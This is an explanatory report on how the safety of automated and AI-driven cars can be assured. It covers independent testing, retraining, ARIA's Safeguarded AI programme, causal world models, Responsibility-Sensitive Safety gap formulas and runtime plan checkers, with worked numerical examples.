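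An independent assessor can help with this and with the objection that the developer writes its own case. The UN rules provide for audits, and the British system includes government authorisation, a regulator for cars in use and independent investigation. However, an assessor who only reads the developer's documents depends on the developer's choice of tests. In the parked-vehicle branch, the assessor could pick 200 streets that the developer had never seen. Two hundred runs without a collision would rule out only a failure rate above about 1.5%, but the developer could not have tuned the policy to those streets.

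Retraining is harder to deal with because it can alter weights throughout an end-to-end network. An update meant to improve the car at roundabouts may change how it passes parked vans. In a modular car, developers can argue that the tests of an unchanged module remain valid. After retraining an end-to-end network, they need a reason to believe that the evidence for each claim, gathered on the old network, also applies to the new one.

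The UN rules partly limit this problem. According to Bennett Jones, cars can't rely on systems that modify themselves by learning in real time, so a safety case can refer to a fixed version of the software. The Warwick framework requires developers to assess the effects of each change, repeat tests and update the safety case. But if any behaviour may have changed, the assessment can't rule out many effects. With 100 claims like the one about parked vehicles, each release would need 300,000 simulations and 10,000 track runs. The simulations may be feasible, though they are only as good as the simulator, but the track runs would be very hard to manage.

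Retraining the network invalidates the braking results but not the test manager's CV or the audit of the company's procedures. Much of the evidence in the Warwick case study is like the CV and the audit: it remains valid after retraining, but it is the least informative about how the new network drives.

Monitoring can reveal faults that the tests missed, but only after the car has exposed the public to them. It also depends on someone noticing the faults, as the Austin school district did with Waymo's cars, so regulators should not rely on manufacturers' reports alone. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

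Neither paper reports a test of its proposal on a deployed vehicle. Chen and colleagues applied theirs to a real company's system, but published only part of a safety case and no results from using it. Yu and colleagues' example uses only a simulator. Researchers could test either method by giving two teams the same car with several known faults, letting only one team use the method, and comparing how many faults each team finds.

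## SAFER-ADS and Safeguarded AI: the search for quantitative guarantees

Most of the evidence about how a car drives comes from tests, which cover only a sample of the situations it will meet, whereas a mathematical proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop such guarantees for AI systems. One of its grants went to SAFER-ADS, a driving project at the University of York. Nobody appears to have proved a whole learned driving policy safe, but engineers can prove narrower properties, such as a sufficient following distance, and check each of the car's plans against them.

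### Model, specification and verifier

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and his co-authors described the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview with two proponents, outlines its three parts. A world model predicts, in numbers, how an AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system's proposed actions lead to acceptable outcomes according to the world model. For a car, the verifier might have to prove:

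P( serious collision | world model, plan ) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest probability of a collision that the specification allows. The world model must be in a form that a verifier can analyze, such as equations for how vehicles move and brake. Generated video like ReSim's would give the verifier little it could analyze.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann writes that a specification could, for example, set an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. It isn't obvious what doing nothing means for a car, because standing still is harmless in a parking bay but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

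The evidence that a system meets its specification is called a certificate. One kind, a barrier function, assigns a number to every state of the car and its surroundings. The number is positive where the car starts and negative wherever it has crashed. If the model's equations imply that the number can never fall from positive to negative, the car can never crash in the model. Finding such a function may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. Ammann therefore wants AI to search for the function and a small, trusted program to check it.

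A proof of this kind is about the model. Its value on the road also depends on whether the model's assumptions hold there:

actual risk ≤ proven limit + probability that an assumption fails

Suppose a proof limits serious collisions to one in a million trips, but one of its assumptions fails on one trip in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The combined limit is then 101 in a million. Making the proof's limit ten times stricter would lower the combined limit only to 100.1 in a million, so most of the remaining work would be on the assumptions.

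### What ARIA funded, and what it dropped

The programme initially aimed to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that its actions must pass. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on guarantees for particular uses, including business processes and the electricity grid.

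SAFER-ADS appears to be one of the nine. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) reports a £460,000 grant to find out how frontier AI, the most capable general models, could safely run a complete automated driving system in simulation. Engineers have some experience of assuring narrow components, such as a network that classifies objects. The team, led by Simon Burton, planned to use simulated scenarios to study what changes when AI takes on much more of the driving. It also planned a safety case compatible with existing car standards and regulation. A sister project at York, ULTIMATE, works on the mathematics of modelling uncertain systems.

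Dalrymple then cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised AI work into its mathematical tools. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

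The second change affects driving more directly. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the programme's main applications will now be in cybersecurity, and the planned second round of funding for physical systems will not go ahead. First-round projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may receive extensions. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

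These decisions are weak evidence about whether guarantees for cars are possible, since ARIA's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. But they make it less likely that the programme will test the idea in a car. In an interview relayed in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple said that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing is to control the damage.

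SAFER-ADS does not appear to have published simulation results. Members of its team have published work on the theory, including an argument about what a world model would need before a safety case could rely on it.

### Why prediction is not assurance

Jie Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that predicting the world and justifying confidence in a system are different tasks. In her example, a world model may learn that crashes are more common when visibility is poor, but this correlation doesn't establish how the risk changes when visibility itself gets worse, which a safety case needs to do.

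The following invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose that fog often coincides with ice, and that both contribute to crashes:

| | Crashes per 10,000 trips on dry roads | Crashes per 10,000 trips on icy roads | Share of trips on ice | Crashes per 10,000 trips overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good visibility | 1 | 10 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Poor visibility | 2 | 20 | 80% | 16.4 |

In the recordings, crashes are almost nine times as common when visibility is poor. But on any given road surface, poor visibility only doubles the risk. The rest of the difference comes from icy roads. A company that relied on the overall figures might spend money on sensors that work in fog and still have most of the crashes.

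The opposite error is also possible. If human drivers slow down enough in fog to cancel out the danger, the recordings will show no link between fog and crashes. A model trained on these recordings could predict crashes accurately and still not warn a developer that fog is dangerous for a car that doesn't slow down.

Causal notation separates the two questions. P(crash | fog) is the crash rate on trips that happened to be foggy. P(crash | do(fog)) is the rate if something made the same trips foggy and changed nothing else. If a fifth of all trips are on ice, the second can be calculated from the table:

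P(crash | do(fog)) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per 10,000

The same calculation for clear air gives 2.8, which recovers the true doubling. The calculation works only because the table separates dry roads from icy ones. If nobody had recorded the ice, a larger dataset would have produced the same wrong answer with less statistical uncertainty.

Others have reached similar conclusions about testing. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through the sensors, the model's memory, the scoring of plans or the execution of the chosen action. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* observes that standard scores don't test whether a model can evaluate actions the car never took. Its benchmark uses the MetaDrive simulator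 to run the different paths and speeds a planner could have chosen at one recorded moment, and records the short-term safety outcome of each. This tests interventions on the car's own actions, but Zou's argument also covers changes the car doesn't control, such as fog or a failing sensor.

Zou expects advances in prediction from current world models to be an essential foundation for later systems, but thinks safety also requires an explicit record of assumptions, causes and operating limits.

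### Structural causal world models

As a remedy, York proposes a second kind of world model, a structural causal model written for safety engineers. Each quantity in the model has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes, usually with some random variation. To work out what would happen if visibility fell, an engineer replaces the equation for visibility with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

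*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) extends this into a description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The description combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that software can check, and it covers the state of the car as well as its surroundings. The researchers illustrate the method with driving examples, mainly to trace the causes of hazards and derive safety requirements from them. They also propose it as a basis for monitoring the car on the road.

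A simplified example, not from the paper, shows how a requirement could follow from such a model. How far away the car can detect an obstacle depends on visibility. Its stopping distance, given by the same formula as in the parked-vehicle example, depends on its speed, its response time and the road surface. The requirement is that the car can stop within its detection distance.

Suppose fog cuts the detection distance to 30 metres, and the response time is 0.5 seconds. On a dry road where the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the highest permissible speed is about 58 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the limit is about 43 km/h. An engineer can change the visibility or the surface separately and calculate the new limit, and a monitor in the car could use the same equations to enforce it.

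The model's accuracy depends on which causes the engineers include. If they leave out worn tyres, the calculated limit will be too high for a car that has them, and nothing in the calculation will show the omission. Traffic is also hard to model this way because vehicles keep entering and leaving the scene, while an ordinary structural causal model has a fixed set of variables. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) extends these models so that the set can change, so this problem looks manageable. Choosing the right causes is harder and depends on people who understand driving.

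In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, York researchers Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine where the uncertainty in such safety arguments comes from. They conclude only that extending and combining conventional assurance methods "may go some way" to closing the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems.

### A formal rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye researchers published in 2017, is an example of formal driving rules. It expresses five principles mathematically: keep a safe distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. A car that follows these rules is meant never to cause a collision, though it may not be able to avoid every collision that others cause.

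For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is:

gap = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_own) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_lead)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. During the response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at b_own or harder, while the front car brakes at b_lead at most.

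The formula describes a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until the response time is over, then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It promises to brake at 4 or more, and the front car can brake at up to 8:

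gap = 7.5 + 0.25 + 16² ÷ 8 − 15² ÷ 16

= 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 metres

If the gap is at least this large and the assumptions hold, the rear car stops before it reaches the front one. A few lines of algebra prove this for every case, which no amount of testing could do.

The minimum gap depends heavily on the promised braking. Raising the rear car's promised braking from 4 to 6 metres per second squared cuts the gap from about 25 metres to about 15. The choice also affects other traffic. With cars 5 metres long, a lane moving at 15 metres per second carries about 1,760 cars an hour at the larger gap and 2,700 at the smaller one. Other drivers may also pull into a 25-metre gap, forcing the car to drop back again.

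### Checking each plan before the car follows it

A formal rule can constrain a learned policy even if nobody can prove anything about the network itself. In runtime checking, a simpler component examines each trajectory before the car follows it. A typical design works like this:

1. The network proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker calculates where the car would be when it next replans, and whether it could still carry out an emergency manoeuvre from there, such as braking to a stop in its lane.
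3. If it could, the car follows the trajectory and stores that emergency manoeuvre.
4. If it could not, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it stored last time.

If the car starts with a safe emergency manoeuvre available, it always has one, as long as the assumptions hold. Suppose the two cars from the example are 26 metres apart and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car would be doing 15.2 metres per second and would need a gap of 26.6 metres. The gap would be slightly less than 26 metres, so the checker rejects the plan.

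Engineers only have to verify the checker and the emergency manoeuvre, which are far smaller than the network. The proof also remains valid when the developer retrains the network, whereas test results for the old network may no longer apply. Waymo's validation layer has a similar role, but it uses AI, so it is harder to verify than a formula.

Guan and Li (2026), of Tsinghua University, point out in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* that many checkers block a dangerous action without testing whether the network can drive safely from the situation in which the intervention leaves the car. They divide situations into those from which the original policy will stay safe indefinitely, those from which a correction could bring the car back to that safe set, and those beyond recovery. Their system leaves the policy alone in the first group. In the second,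 a switch lets a small additional network adjust the planned path until the car is back in the safe set.

They tested the system in 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. The original policy collided or left the drivable area in 244 of them. The added network prevented this in 117, which is the reported 48% reduction in safety incidents. But it also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the total fell from 244 to 140, a 43% reduction. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data fixed almost as many unsafe scenarios (45.5%) but made 593 safe ones unsafe, which would raise the total to about 726. Limiting where a correction applies therefore greatly reduced its side effects.

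Guan and Li describe their method as guaranteeing safety under recoverable disturbances. This guarantee is narrow because it covers only disturbances from which some correction would bring the car back safely. Their proof also assumes that the car's next state follows exactly from its current state and action, and that each situation's group is known. In the tests, neural networks estimated the groups, and the switch opened when the estimates crossed chosen thresholds. In about 17% of the originally unsafe scenarios, it never opened. The result is good evidence for selective correction, but it doesn't show what a verified checker would achieve.

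### Perception errors and assumptions about other people

If a checker gets its list of road users from the same perception network as the driving policy, a pedestrian missing from that list will be missing from both the plan and the check. A separate detector with different sensors helps, provided it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the perception network.

Proponents reply that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit, so the car can monitor for signs that they have failed. Ammann wants software to check during operation whether new observations fit the mathematical model. Ma and colleagues similarly propose that a system should look again, revise its plan or decline to act when current evidence doesn't support the premises of a safety check. This would work well for gradual changes such as thickening fog, but less well for a child hidden behind an SUV, because nothing the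 car observes contradicts the model until the child appears.

Assumptions about other people are just as important. The RSS example assumes that the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared at most. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the rear car needs a gap of nearly 40 metres. With the minimum gap of 25.7 metres, it would hit the wreck at about 38 km/h despite obeying the rule. A stricter assumption would prevent this but would require a longer gap on every journey.

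RSS's defenders accept that a car must assume some limit on other people's behaviour, because one that prepared for every physically possible action could hardly move. But they argue that a written limit can be debated. The dispute over the Santa Monica collision is about whether the taxi was cautious enough beside a queue of cars at a school. A formal rule would have required someone to decide beforehand how fast a child might run out of a gap, and regulators could have examined that number. An end-to-end network can contain a similar assumption that nobody has written down.

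### Courtesy, context and unnecessary stops

A rule against collisions still permits much unpleasant driving. If a car follows a cyclist and both travel at 5 metres per second, RSS allows a gap of 5.7 metres, using the same values as before. In their ethics simulation, Suryana and colleagues assumed that cyclists feel crowded when a car is less than 8 metres behind. On that assumption, the car could follow too closely for the cyclist's comfort for several minutes without breaking the rule.

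Many traffic laws are also unrelated to distance. A Waymo passing a stopped school bus may never come close enough to anyone to violate RSS. Engineers can write a separate rule that the car must wait while the bus's signals are active, but checking that rule requires determining whether the signals are active. The Waymo in Austin sent that question to a remote worker, who answered it incorrectly.

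The usual reply is that the checker only sets an outer limit, and the learned policy supplies courtesy and judgement within it. This division is sensible, but it means the proof covers little of what people want from a car beyond avoiding crashes. Ammann's plan also includes research on how the people affected by a system could deliberate about which risks are acceptable. Cyclists could then have a say in the risk limits that an engineer would otherwise pick.

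A checker can also intervene too often. If it wrongly rejects one plan in 10,000 and the car replans ten times a second, the car will make an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre about every 17 minutes. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and it is not always the safest response to a real danger. In one of Guan and Li's simulations, a vehicle entered from the side as the car slowed for a red light. The original policy braked harder and still collided, while the corrected car avoided the collision by speeding up slightly. The simulated side vehicle repeated its recorded movements, whereas a real driver might have reacted differently to either choice.

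Engineers can reduce unnecessary interventions by using less pessimistic assumptions, for example by assuming that the car can brake harder on roads that appear dry. The safety margin then depends on that judgement being right. If a car keeps the 15-metre gap calculated for braking at 6 metres per second squared, but the road allows only 4, it will hit the car in front at about 33 km/h in the worst case.
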